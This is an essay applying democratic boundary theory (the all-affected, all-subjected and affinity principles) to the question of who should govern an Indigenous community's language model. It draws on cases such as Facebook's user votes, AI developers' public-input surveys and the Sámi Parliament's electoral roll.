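The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a famous counterexample. If four men propose marriage to a woman, her choice deeply affects all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

Fung replies by limiting the principle to organizations, so it doesn't cover private choices. Other defenders say that rights such as the woman's right to choose her husband come first, and the principle governs only what those rights leave open. Under either limit, the suitors get no vote on whom she marries. Similarly, learners of a language may badly need an old singer's recordings, but that need gives them no vote on whether he records.

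A second counterexample is harder to answer because it concerns an organization. Candidates have the most at stake in a hiring decision, but nobody would put them on the hiring panel. Miller adds that employees of firms bidding for a government contract should have no part in awarding it, even though their jobs may depend on the result. A people that licenses its model to one of three software companies is in the same position as the government. The companies' staff have a strong interest in the choice, but it would not be impartial if they could vote on it.

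Defenders can again appeal to a right, here the university's right to choose its own staff. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, answers that this right does not settle who within the university should choose. It could be the whole department, a small committee or a committee with outside experts, and any of these may be reasonable, depending on how large and quarrelsome the department is. Only the first fits the all-affected principle at all easily. When the principle does give the right answer, she argues, the answer is right because of other values, such as good teaching and research. She finds the principle more useful for *how* to decide, since whoever has the power should usually take the interests of affected people into account. Even this has exceptions. A hiring panel should treat candidates fairly, but it should not choose between them by who most needs the salary.

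Lagerspetz reaches a similar conclusion. He would still give affected people a right to be heard, which can include rights to information and consultation, to complain, to appeal or sue, and sometimes to demand that decision-makers reconsider. He observes that organizations outside the state rarely give everyone they affect equal power. Hospitals and universities, for example, hear from groups through representatives.

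Considering affected people's interests without giving them a vote is attractive for a model, but it leaves them dependent on the good faith of whoever does the considering. Fung reports a 2011 study by Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeijken, who asked leaders of international charities whom their organizations should answer to. The leaders named donors and boards, but also the people the charities serve. When asked whom they actually answered to, they named mainly donors and boards. So people may sincerely believe they owe others consideration and still have no working way to give it. All-male parliaments could also have considered women's interests, but a right to be heard seems a poor substitute for the vote women lacked.

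Fung places several other kinds of influence between a vote and a promise of consideration. Influence can be active, when people press their own case, or passive, when circumstances make the organization attend to them even if they do nothing. It can also be direct or pass through someone else. Fung uses wages as an example. The table applies the scheme to a patient whose clinic uses the community's model to translate.

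| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The patient sits on the board that approves medical vocabulary | The clinic also pays for human interpreters, so the community loses the patient's custom if the model is bad |
| Indirect | The patient votes for a health authority that sets standards for translation | The engineers share a professional norm against releasing untested medical tools |

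Fung requires at least one of the four forms for each person an organization regularly or deeply affects. This makes the principle much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. He counts a rock star's campaign as giving Africans with AIDS some influence over aid policy, since the campaigners would have had other goals if those people had had other needs. But the patients could not have corrected the rock star if he had misunderstood them. Fung accepts that active forms must have a substantial place. Someone a model deeply affects seems to need at least one of the two active forms to have a say.

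### Votes in proportion to stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that voting power should rise with a person's stake in the decision. The usual argument for one person, one vote is that equal respect requires equal power, and they think it implicitly assumes that stakes are about equal. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal votes let people who hardly care outvote those with much more at stake, and "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes."

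Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give an example with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different voter, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everybody loses what they care about most. If each voter's weight is their share of the total effect, all three pass. Angell and Huseby want the weights recalculated for every decision, because the aim is to give people control over their own lives.

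Theorists disagree about how to set the weights. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, so that nobody has more power over the world than anyone else. Angell and Huseby object that this can leave one person with less say over her own life than another, merely to balance an unrelated vote elsewhere. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie stakes to a theory of social justice and would allow extra weight for the worst-off. Angell and Huseby take this to mean that a stake is the gap between what people have and what they are due, so someone a decision barely affects could outvote someone whose plans depend on it. This reading may be unfair to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who write of "the impact of decisions on individual advantage." It is harder to answer the other objection, that people disagree about justice and a system that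 builds one theory of it into the weights settles that disagreement before anyone votes.

Weighted votes also have an unpleasant history. Lagerspetz recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia sorted voters into three classes by tax, which let a well-off minority dominate. Defenders of such systems said that public decisions affected the rich more. Angell and Huseby answer that the money at stake is a bad measure of how strong an interest is. A small group of poor people about to lose a site that matters to their traditional way of life may have a stronger claim than a billionaire who has invested in the site. By the same reasoning, a tourism company should not outvote the elders just because it expects to earn more from their stories.

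Suppose the committee in the invented case weights the vote on the stories. It judges that the stories matter most to people who live where others still tell them, and least to outside users.

| Group | Weight | Weighted votes in favour | All weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Enrolled speakers at home | 4 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| B. Enrolled non-speakers at home | 3 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| C. Enrolled speakers away | 2 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
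| D. Enrolled non-speakers away | 1 | 17,500 | 25,000 |
| E. Speakers not enrolled | 1 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| F. Outside users | 0.2 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 75,100 | 154,000 |

Support drops from 64.7% with equal votes to 48.8% with weighted votes, and the proposal fails. But if the committee raises group D's weight from 1 to 1.5, support is 50.4% and the proposal passes. The tipping point is a weight of 1.38. The proposal would also pass, by 200 weighted votes, if the committee lowered group A's weight from 4 to 3.

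No measurement could tell the committee whether 1 or 1.5 is correct. The answer depends on how much the stories mean to people who grew up far away from them and cannot follow them in the original, and members at home and members away are likely to disagree about that. Lagerspetz objects more generally that weighting works only once people agree on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, how strongly, and how to balance those interests. By then, people have already settled most of the political questions. The objection also applies to an ordinary voters' list, which gives everybody a weight of one or zero. But a list gives people fewer numbers to argue about, and an argument about whether someone belongs is easier to follow than one about whether a weight should be 1 or 1.5.

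### Speakers, people the model describes, and outsiders

Writers on AI have embraced the principle. Noorman and Swierstra, whose work Wielinga and Buijsman discuss, treat AI systems as parts of political systems and want "empowered inclusion," in which the people affected by AI systems have real power to shape them. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) claims this right for every affected individual and community, and calls for collective ownership of data and oversight by stakeholders.

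Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in governing AI. He argues that legitimacy does not require it, and that it duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, has moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general, identifying eight arguments that seem plausible at first but that they consider misconceptions.

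How strongly Himmelreich's objections apply to a community's model depends on who built it. The Cherokee Nation already has a government that can answer for its legal assistant, so a separate assembly of everyone the assistant affects might well be redundant. A volunteer project may have no institution that such an assembly would duplicate. The worry about resources applies to both, because five or six votes a year on a model would favour people with free evenings, who are not necessarily the people it affects most.

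It also helps to separate the affected into groups. For speakers of the language, the effects are mostly mild and constant. If the trainers choose one dialect for the model's answers, children from the other valleys will hear that dialect every day at school. Many of the people affected have not been born. Lagerspetz holds that the principle cannot cover them, because they cannot take part in anything. Someone may speak for their interests, but this is not participation because they have not authorized that person. That is a large omission for a model meant to keep a language alive, so a community may want to appoint a spokesman for future speakers even though the principle does not require one.

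The model may describe only a few people but affect them severely. For example, the old recordings might mention an illness in a certain family, and the model might repeat it to anyone who asks. The family's twelve living members may not speak the language or belong to the people. Even with a weight of 100 each, they would have 1,200 votes, less than 1% of the total in the weighted count above. They need control over one narrow matter, such as a veto on answers about their family, rather than more voting power.

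Outsiders are the hardest to identify, let alone enfranchise. A committee that lets people download its model cannot know who will use the copies, or on whom, whereas a government planning a nuclear test can use the wind direction to predict where fallout will drift. Suppose a police force in another country uses a copy to transcribe telephone calls. A man whose calls are transcribed has a great deal at stake, but he may not know that the model exists, and no forecast would have identified him as someone who should have a vote. The committee can do more for him by keeping the weights on its own servers and refusing the police access than by trying to include him in the vote.

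## People subject to the model and people who use it

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a body binds or coerces. It would leave out the family whose medical history turns up in the model's answers, because they are seriously affected but nobody has ordered them to do anything. Supporters like the principle because it promises a shorter and clearer list than the all-affected principle. Miller quotes Dahl's 1989 version, which includes in the constituency every adult "subject to the binding collective decisions of the association."

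A person can be subject to a body in two ways. As Valentini explains in *Who Should Decide?*, the body may coerce people, forcing them to act in certain ways by threatening sanctions, or it may issue commands that claim authority over them. A state does both to nearly everyone on its territory, so the difference seldom matters there. But if a people's education department tells teachers to follow the model's spelling and never penalizes those who don't, it claims authority over them without coercing them.

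### Why being bound might earn a vote

The usual defence of the principle appeals to autonomy. Goodin and Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), connect it with Rousseau and Kant's idea that autonomous people give laws to themselves. On this view, a people governs itself when those who make the rules are also those who must follow them.

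Valentini thinks this argument is mostly metaphor. In the hypothetical vote on traditional stories, 28,500 of the 60,000 enrolled members oppose the proposal and lose. The rule then binds them against their will, and it is hard to see how casting a losing vote makes the rule their own. She accepts that taking part expresses their equal status and may give them a sense of ownership over the result, but these goods compete with others, such as stability and respect for basic rights.

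Miller's defence avoids the difficulty. People who live under enforceable rules risk domination by whoever writes the rules. A voice and a vote protect them to some extent, though never completely, and can do so even when they lose a particular vote.

Still, much coercion seems legitimate without a vote. Valentini points out that she may call the police to keep you out of her apartment without giving you a say in the decision. A teacher claims authority over her pupils without giving them a vote on the exam. Similarly, if a community keeps its recordings behind a password and would sue a tourism company that broke in, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't entitle the company to a vote on who gets the password.

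### How far subjection spreads

Goodin argued in 2016 that this principle, too, leads to a worldwide electorate, and that people who hope it will keep electorates roughly as they are "will be sorely disappointed." States now outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, and sometimes enforce those laws abroad. The American PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, forbids anyone anywhere to give terrorists material support.

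Even an ordinary rule can cover everyone, depending on how one reads it. Suppose the community's licence requires anyone who uses the model in advertising to pay a fee. The distinction that Goodin and Arrhenius draw in Bowman's volume gives two readings:

- Narrow scope: for every person x, if x uses the model in advertising, then x has a duty to pay.
- Wide scope: every person x has a duty to pay if x uses the model in advertising.

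On the narrow reading, only advertisers are subject to the rule on what advertisers pay, so only they would vote on it. On the wide reading, everyone on earth is subject to it and would have a vote. Goodin and Arrhenius also consider a mixed reading, which first fixes who falls under the body's jurisdiction and then counts all of those people as subject to all of its rules. This comes closest to what states do and explains why Swedes who never drive can vote on seat-belt laws. But a state has a territory before the voting starts, while a language society still has to decide whom its rules cover. Miller makes the same complaint about the principle in general, arguing that it can identify the people subject to a body only after someone has settled the body's domain and scope.

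Miller also replies to Goodin that few people outside the United States know American prosecutors could charge them with crimes they might hypothetically commit, and that such laws have little effect on their lives. In Miller's view, subjection entitles people to a vote only when it shapes their lives by opening some options and closing others. Where a state's laws do reach too far abroad, Miller would have the state stop making them and rely on agreements with other states.

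Valentini's experience seems to weaken this reply. While she lived in Britain, British and American law both threatened to punish her for theft on their territory, and she was equally unlikely to steal in either place. If British law counted for more because it was more likely to affect her life, then the test seems to be whether a law affects her. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which would have to supplement it anyway. That seems right, and Miller himself admits that subjection can be too narrow a test. When a residents' association plants trees, it binds nobody, but he thinks residents should have a say. Choosing a dialect for the model is a similar case.

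Subjection is still worth distinguishing from the other ways a model can affect people, because it gives a committee two fairly definite questions to answer: what can a person no longer do because of a rule, and who could lift that rule?

### When a model subjects anyone

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the people who set an AI system's rules coerce its users. One of their examples is a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant doesn't command the shopper, so the issue is coercion more than authority, and any coercer would be whoever chose the rule. But a shopper who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat herself, is as free as the customer of a vegan supermarket. She may lose that freedom if the assistant becomes the standard way to shop, by law or in practice.

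Steingrüber and Baum use "coercion" more broadly than Valentini does, to mean restricting people's freedom to act as they wish, with or without a threat. By Valentini's definition, an assistant's refusal does not coerce anyone, but a law that made people shop through the assistant would.

A learner who practises verbs with the community's model and dislikes its dialect can stop using it, so neither definition makes her subject to the committee. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Democratic AI is Possible* that switching is often harder than it sounds, because AI systems work poorly together and companies build them into devices and services. They also mention people who come to depend on a model economically or emotionally. If leaving is hard enough, using a model can become close to compulsory, but a learner who also has a grammar book is far from that situation.

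A benefits office that makes people apply through the model is different, because claimants who refuse lose money and so are subject to the model on both readings. But the office imposes the requirement and could drop it, so their first claim is to a say in how the office runs. They also have a claim on the model's committee if the committee words the questions about disability and the office accepts them as written. The simplest remedy may be a paper form, which would end the subjection without changing anyone's vote. A school that requires the model subjects its pupils in much the same way, but the exam example suggests that this alone doesn't entitle them to a vote. Their parents are better placed to demand one.

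The hardest case is a model that is the only one working in a person's language. Suppose an elder speaks no other language. When the committee releases the model, she has one more option than before, even if the committee's rule stops the model from discussing contraception. Two years later the local clinic dismisses its interpreters because the model is cheaper, and she can no longer ask about contraception at all. The rule hasn't changed, but it now closes an option she used to have. Her bilingual neighbour has lost much less because he can use another model.

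Under Valentini's definition, the elder still isn't coerced, because nobody has threatened her. Steingrüber and Baum's broader definition fits her situation better. Their remedy is to ensure that people can always choose among several systems with different rules. That is expensive for a small language, which may have only one good body of recordings. The committee could let others adapt its model, but that would mean handing out the weights and losing control of the copies. Keeping one interpreter at the clinic would be cheaper. If nobody will pay for that either, people like the elder have a strong claim to a vote on what the model refuses, whether or not they are enrolled.

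### A company's outsiders and a community's outsiders

In *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, William Chan (2026) applies four tests to companies' decisions about AI. The tests are whether a decision affects people's interests, whether they share solidarity with the others who decide, whether the organization can compel them, and whether including them has good effects, such as better decisions or a better-informed public.

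Perhaps everyone in the world passes the first test. Chan argues that employees also share a culture and interests, and often have to obey their managers or risk their jobs. Outsiders generally lack these ties, and they can learn about AI without joining a company's committees. Chan concludes that companies may give outsiders less than an equal say in research, design and internal oversight. Companies can still ask outsiders for advice, as they already do when they invite people to test a product before its release. Chan therefore thinks proposals for wider participation are hardly controversial if they would add only some outside input, but need a much stronger justification if they would give outsiders equal power.

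Chan mainly worries that employees who raise ethical concerns have too little power against their bosses, and workplace democracy would give them more. But a whole workforce might put profit before safety, so Chan also wants democratic states to control companies from outside.

The argument is weakest on compulsion. A manager can tell an engineer what to work on, but that doesn't subject the engineer to the rules of the finished product. Chan illustrates the all-subjected principle with a state that makes citizens report their health through an app every week and may prosecute those who don't. If a company designed that app, the people compelled to use it would be outside the company.

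The conclusion is weaker for a model built from a community's own data. For example, a language society might employ two engineers from elsewhere but not the elders who gave the recordings.

| Test | The engineers | The recorded elders |
|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Their jobs depend on the project | The model uses their voices and stories |
| Solidarity | With their colleagues | With the people whose language it is |
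| Subjection | They must follow the society's instructions | The society can't command them, though their people's own rules may bind them |
| Effects of inclusion | They know how training works | They know when an answer is wrong and which stories are unfit for strangers |

The elders do at least as well as the engineers on these tests, so the tests give no reason to offer the elders a smaller say. The solidarity and subjection tests depend heavily on which group one starts from. The elders are outsiders if one starts from the society's payroll, and the engineers are outsiders if one starts from the people. Starting from the payroll is at least natural for a company.

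None of the tests depends on who supplied the material, either. Under OCAP, a First Nation's claim to its information doesn't require solidarity with a company's staff. If a company had built the same model from the recordings without asking, Chan's reasoning would favour its employees over the elders, which seems the wrong way round.

### Users as a constituency

Developers often find it easiest to consult users because they already have a list of accounts, but the list is a poor guide to how many people use the model or who they are. A teacher may use one account with thirty pupils, and a tourism company may open five hundred for its staff. A patient whose clinic uses the model to translate has no account, nor does anyone who runs a downloaded copy. Someone must also decide whether a person who tried the model once, last year, still counts as a user.

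Anyone who can open several accounts can vote several times. In the invented case, 37,500 of the 50,000 users favour letting the model retell traditional stories. If only 1% of each side votes, the proposal wins by 375 to 125, and one opponent with 251 extra accounts can defeat it. The committee could demand proof of identity, but that would shut out people without papers and require collecting more data about everyone else. If it accepted only names on the people's roll, it would be deciding who can vote by membership rather than use.

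Users also differ from other affected people because users can often leave. A learner who dislikes the model can close her account, but the family whose illness the model reveals and the man whose calls a foreign police force transcribes with a copy of it have no account to close. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. By these criteria, a vote limited to users excludes many of the people with the strongest claim to a vote.

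Departures also change the electorate. If 5,000 of the 12,500 users who oppose the proposal leave because of it, support among the remaining users rises from 75% to 83% without anyone changing their mind. A committee that tracked only this figure would wrongly conclude that it was doing better.

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held votes of this kind among its users on changes to its terms and policies. It promised to follow the result if turnout passed 30%, but turnout never came close.

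| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million | Facebook adopted the new terms, which the vote had backed |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | About 254 million | Facebook did not follow the vote |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 1 billion | 0.07% | About 300 million | Facebook adopted changes that 88% of voters had opposed |

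After the first vote, Facebook's lawyer said the company would accept the result even though it wasn't binding, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Facebook also planned to lower the turnout threshold for binding votes, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but the threshold was still 30% in 2012. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that this threshold was hard to reach in the one-week voting period.

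The threshold also depended on what counted as a user. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* bases the June 2012 target on the 845 million people who were active each month. Using all 900 million members would have raised the target by 16.5 million votes, about 48 times the number of people who voted.

The December vote was partly about users' right to vote on future changes, and DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) predicted that it would be the last. Facebook's vice-president for public policy reported in a post, *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), that 589,141 voters wanted to keep the existing policies. According to the post, user comments and talks with regulators had led to clearer wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. The comments therefore seem to have achieved more than the votes.

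Many users may have missed the vote or seen no point in an advisory ballot, so the low turnout doesn't prove that they were content. But the votes didn't really constrain Facebook, which followed the result that favoured its proposal and overrode the ones that didn't. A community that wants its users' votes to count would do better to set a threshold that people can reach, or to draw a random sample of users and commit to following the sample's decision.

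### Whom AI developers have asked

AI developers have mostly consulted samples of people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans proposed and ranked ways to make AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to consider the findings and respond to them.

Later that year Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with the same organization on a public constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About 1,000 Americans voted on proposed rules or added their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic sought a sample that roughly matched the country's adults in age, gender, income and geography.

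The paper on this work, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), treats choosing a target population as the first stage of the method. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on a developer's, and the first showed less bias on nine social dimensions. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show what a different public would have chosen. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later released a model trained partly on one clause from the exercise.

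OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarizes the study, says the participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. OpenAI still set the agenda, because the test requests were derived from principles in the Model Spec. In a description of how it maintains the document, OpenAI says it is continuing to invest in this kind of public feedback.

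The largest of these exercises took place in November and December 2025, when Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov for its Anthropic Public Record. It was the company's first survey of the general public, including people who don't use AI. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey and expand it outside the United States.

None of these groups matches the developers' users. Anthropic's usage data cover people around the world, but both of its exercises asked only Americans, who could take part even if they had never used Claude. Including non-users is an advantage over Facebook's method, because a model may affect them too. Leaving out foreign users, even paying ones, is harder to defend, except as a starting point. OpenAI's sample comes closer to the company's stated aim of reflecting all the people it serves, but a thousand people across 19 countries is only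 about fifty per country on average.

A developer can learn more from a small random sample than from a large, self-selected vote. With 1,000 people drawn at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 3 percentage points, however large the population. Nobody can calculate such a margin for Facebook's 668,872 voters, because they chose to take part and may have differed from everyone else in unknown ways. But sampling does not give the participants any power. Ovadya and colleagues grade democratic processes from level 0, where an organization decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to hold further votes. They put Anthropic's constitution exercise at level 1, where the public informs a decision that the developer still makes. Facebook's rule promised a binding result, which is level 3, but turnout was too low, so the vote stayed at level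 1.

National samples are also nearly useless for learning what a small people wants. If all 60,000 enrolled members in the invented case were American adults, a random sample of 1,000 American adults would probably include none of them, and a sample of 51,993 would include about a dozen.

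## Peoples, tribes and nations

Anyone who wants a small people to decide about a model has to start from membership, as the affinity principle does. The principle gives a say to people who share an identity, whether or not a decision affects or binds them. In the invented case, it gives a vote to the 60,000 enrolled members, and perhaps to a few unenrolled elders whom everyone treats as family, but not to the 20,000 outside users, however much they use the model.

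### Why a shared identity might matter

Supporters of the principle mostly argue that democracy works badly among strangers. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, distinguishes what democracy consists of from what sustains it. Political equality is part of democracy itself and requires equal rights and roughly equal chances to use them. Solidarity, which Song defines as giving other people's interests some weight for their own sake, helps sustain democracy in practice. It helps people deliberate, because someone who gives up a strongly held view so that a meeting can agree has to trust that others will later do the same for her. It also helps keep members equal, since self-interest can explain why the well-off support insurance against illness but hardly why they pay for food stamps.

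A language project needs solidarity for similar reasons. Fluent families have to spend part of the budget on beginners, and people in the valley whose dialect isn't chosen have to keep sending recordings.

Theorists disagree about where such feeling comes from. As Song reports, Miller has argued that only a shared national culture can produce enough of it, while Jürgen Habermas thinks a common allegiance to principles is enough. Song leaves that question open and defends the territory of the state as the boundary. Unlike an electorate that changes with every decision, states secure people's rights, have become places where citizens trust one another, and have representatives who know in advance whom they answer to.

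The evidence on size is too thin to support the argument. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but that may be because voters there think one vote could decide the result. One large statistical study found that bigger countries score better on two common measures of democracy. Song distrusts one of these measures, with some reason, since it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote.

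Drawing the boundary at the state's border would give all the citizens of the surrounding state control over an Indigenous people's model. Song accepts that historical injustice, or a minority that always loses, may justify moving a border. Her reasons for using the state's border also apply to many tribal governments, which have courts, known constituents and a history of acting together. She also discusses Miller's proposal that a foreign legislature hear outsiders' representatives without giving them a vote. The neighbouring people whose clinics use the model could send a representative to the committee on the same terms.

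The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz made a different case in *National Self-Determination* (1990). They describe "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes many important parts of life, from work and marriage to food and holidays. People usually grow up in such a group. They belong to it without having to achieve anything, other members recognize them, and membership is part of how they see themselves. A nation may qualify, while a chess club or the users of an app would not. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

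1. People's well-being and self-respect depend partly on whether their group flourishes and whether others respect it.
2. Self-government is often, though not always, the best way to protect the group.
3. Members are usually the best judges of whether their group needs it.
4. So the group has a right to decide whether to govern itself, provided that it forms a substantial majority in the territory and respects the basic interests of everyone else there.

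Margalit and Raz were writing about statehood, which imposes a government on everyone in a territory. Control of a dictionary or a language model imposes much less on the neighbours, so a weaker version of their argument should be enough to justify it. But their argument is more useful for identifying groups than for deciding who belongs to them. If membership depends partly on mutual recognition, it is unclear whether a man belongs when his cousins say he does and the group's council says he does not.

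### The objection to inherited identity

Suppose two women have taught the language in the same school for twenty years. One had a grandmother on the people's roll, and the other moved there after college. If only the first may vote on how the model teaches verbs, the reason is her ancestry, and it is hard to see why that should matter in a democracy. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini briefly makes the general point that affinity is irrelevant in principle to whether someone should have a say. People who share an identity often also share trust, interests and mutual understanding, which help majority voting to work. On this view identity is a proxy for those things, so excluding the second teacher is a mistake if she has earned the same trust.

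Valentini goes further and argues that no single principle settles who should decide. She separates the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what the right result is. In her examples, Marc chooses which charity gets his money because forcing him would violate his autonomy and defeat the purpose of giving, while a lecturer sets her own exam because that tends to produce fair exams. These answers rest on different values, and she sees no reason why larger decisions should all rest on a single value. She regards democracy as a family of institutions that values such as equality, stability and respect for rights justify in some circumstances but not in others.

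Her own test case is from 2016, when, as an Italian living in Britain, she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more, yet her exclusion from the British vote troubled her more. Her closer tie to Britain could not fully explain this, because she did not resent being left out of ordinary British elections. She offers two explanations. First, it would have been easy to include long-term European residents in the referendum, but not to open an American election to the world. Second, those residents had moved to Britain on the understanding that they would keep their rights as EU citizens, and the vote changed those terms without their participation. She admits that the second explanation is disputable, since every member state could always leave the Union.

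A model built from recordings raises the same issue. Suppose an elder who isn't on the roll recorded forty hours of speech for a school dictionary, and the committee now wants to let a tourism company use a model trained on it. The elder's strongest claim to a say in the decision is that the committee is changing the terms on which he gave the recordings.

Valentini's thesis seems right about cases like this, but it gives a committee less definite guidance than a fixed principle would. People who already control a project can always conclude that the circumstances favour their own list. A fixed principle that gives some bad results in edge cases may therefore be safer than case-by-case judgement by the people who benefit from it.

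### Authority that came before the state

Indigenous claims rest mainly on authority that a people held before the surrounding state existed and did not agree to give up, although they can look like an application of the affinity principle. This authority included deciding who could tell which stories.

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, follows this approach. Three of its articles bear on a model:

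- Article 3 recognizes a right to self-determination, under which Indigenous peoples "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own development.
- Article 31 recognizes a right to maintain, control, protect and develop cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and the intellectual property in them.
- Article 33 recognizes a right to determine "their own identity or membership" by their own customs and traditions, and to decide how their institutions work and who sits in them.

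None of these rights depends on how strongly a decision affects anyone. In the invented case, enrolled members are 60,000 of the 95,000 people with some connection to the model, or 63%. If the stories become popular abroad and outside users grow from 20,000 to 200,000, the members' share falls to 22%. Under a rule that counts everyone affected equally, the people would lose control of its stories because others had come to enjoy them. Its claim under Article 31 would stay the same, much as a country keeps authority over its archives when foreigners start reading them.

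Valentini's view is compatible with a claim based on prior authority. She objected to ancestry and culture as grounds in themselves, whereas prior authority concerns who was governing and what outsiders later took or promised. Treaties strengthen the case, because breaking one changes the terms of a deal in the way she finds troubling.

The claim is also limited to what the people governed, so it supports control over traditional stories more firmly than control over how a general-purpose model explains tax law. The Declaration is not a treaty and places duties mainly on states, so it gives a people little direct power over a foreign company that has a copy of the weights. Prior authority can show that a people should decide, but it does not show who belongs to that people today. Most peoples with a government use a membership roll to determine this.

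### How a membership roll works

A membership roll needs a rule stating which facts count toward membership, evidence of those facts (such as birth certificates or an old census), an office that examines applications, and usually a body that hears appeals. Most rules combine some of the facts below.

| Fact | How it counts | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | An ancestor appears on an older roll, or the applicant has a minimum fraction of the people's ancestry | Those whose ancestors the old officials missed or misclassified, and the grandchildren of mixed marriages |
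| Residence | The applicant, or a parent at the time of the birth, lives on the people's land | Families who left for work or school |
| Self-identification | The applicant declares that they belong | Almost nobody, so few peoples rely on it alone |
| Acceptance | Elders, a council or other members recognize the applicant | People adopted by outsiders as children, or on bad terms with whoever decides |

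Small differences in a descent rule have large effects over time. Suppose a tribe requires one-quarter ancestry, and a woman whose ancestors all belonged to it marries an outsider. If her children and grandchildren also marry outsiders, her grandchildren will still qualify with one-quarter ancestry, but her great-grandchildren will have one eighth and will not. The Cherokee Nation has no minimum fraction. It requires a direct ancestor on the Dawes Rolls, which a federal commission compiled around 1900, and it has more than 450,000 citizens. If tribal citizenship determined who could vote on a model's governance, the electorate would shrink under the first rule and grow under the second, even if no one moved.

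Acceptance can work as a check on the other facts. In the Mabo case of 1992, Justice Brennan of the High Court of Australia wrote that membership of an Indigenous people depends on descent and on mutual recognition by the person and those with traditional authority. This test excludes a stranger with a newly discovered ancestor, but gives considerable power to whoever does the recognizing.

#### The Sámi Parliament in Finland

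The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola Peninsula. In Finland they elect a Sámi Parliament, which looks after their language and culture. A 1995 law opened its electoral roll to people who considered themselves Sámi and met one of three further conditions. The first was that they, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language. The second was that they descended from someone listed in old land, tax or population registers as a "Lapp", an older name for the Sámi. The third was that a parent had been, or could have been, on the roll.

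The Sámi Parliament's bodies decided on applications to join its electoral roll, but rejected applicants could appeal to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court. In 2015 the court ordered the Parliament to admit 93 people it had turned down, in many cases after weighing their circumstances as a whole and not only the listed conditions. The electorate had fewer than 6,000 voters, so the 93 could have moved a result by less than two percentage points. The precedent mattered much more, because a very large number of people in northern Finland may have a distant ancestor in the old registers.

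In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee found that rulings by Finland's Supreme Administrative Court had violated the Sámi's rights to political participation and to enjoy their own culture. In 2024 the court ordered a repeat of the Sámi Parliament's 2023 election because people had been wrongly left off the electoral roll. In 2025 the Finnish legislature removed the condition based on the old registers from the law.

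The applicants also have a serious interest, since many sincerely think of themselves as Sámi and an appeal protects them from a hostile committee. The problem was that appeals went to the state. An appeals body that the Sámi set up themselves could have protected applicants without letting a Finnish court make the final decision on who is Sámi.

#### The Freedmen of the Cherokee and Muscogee nations

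Some Cherokee and Muscogee (Creek) citizens held Black people in slavery before the American Civil War. In treaties with the United States in 1866, both nations agreed that the people they had freed, known as Freedmen, and their descendants would have the rights of native citizens. The Dawes commission later listed Freedmen and citizens "by blood" on separate rolls, often ignoring any Indigenous ancestry among the Freedmen. Membership rules that required an ancestor on the "by blood" rolls then excluded the Freedmen's descendants.

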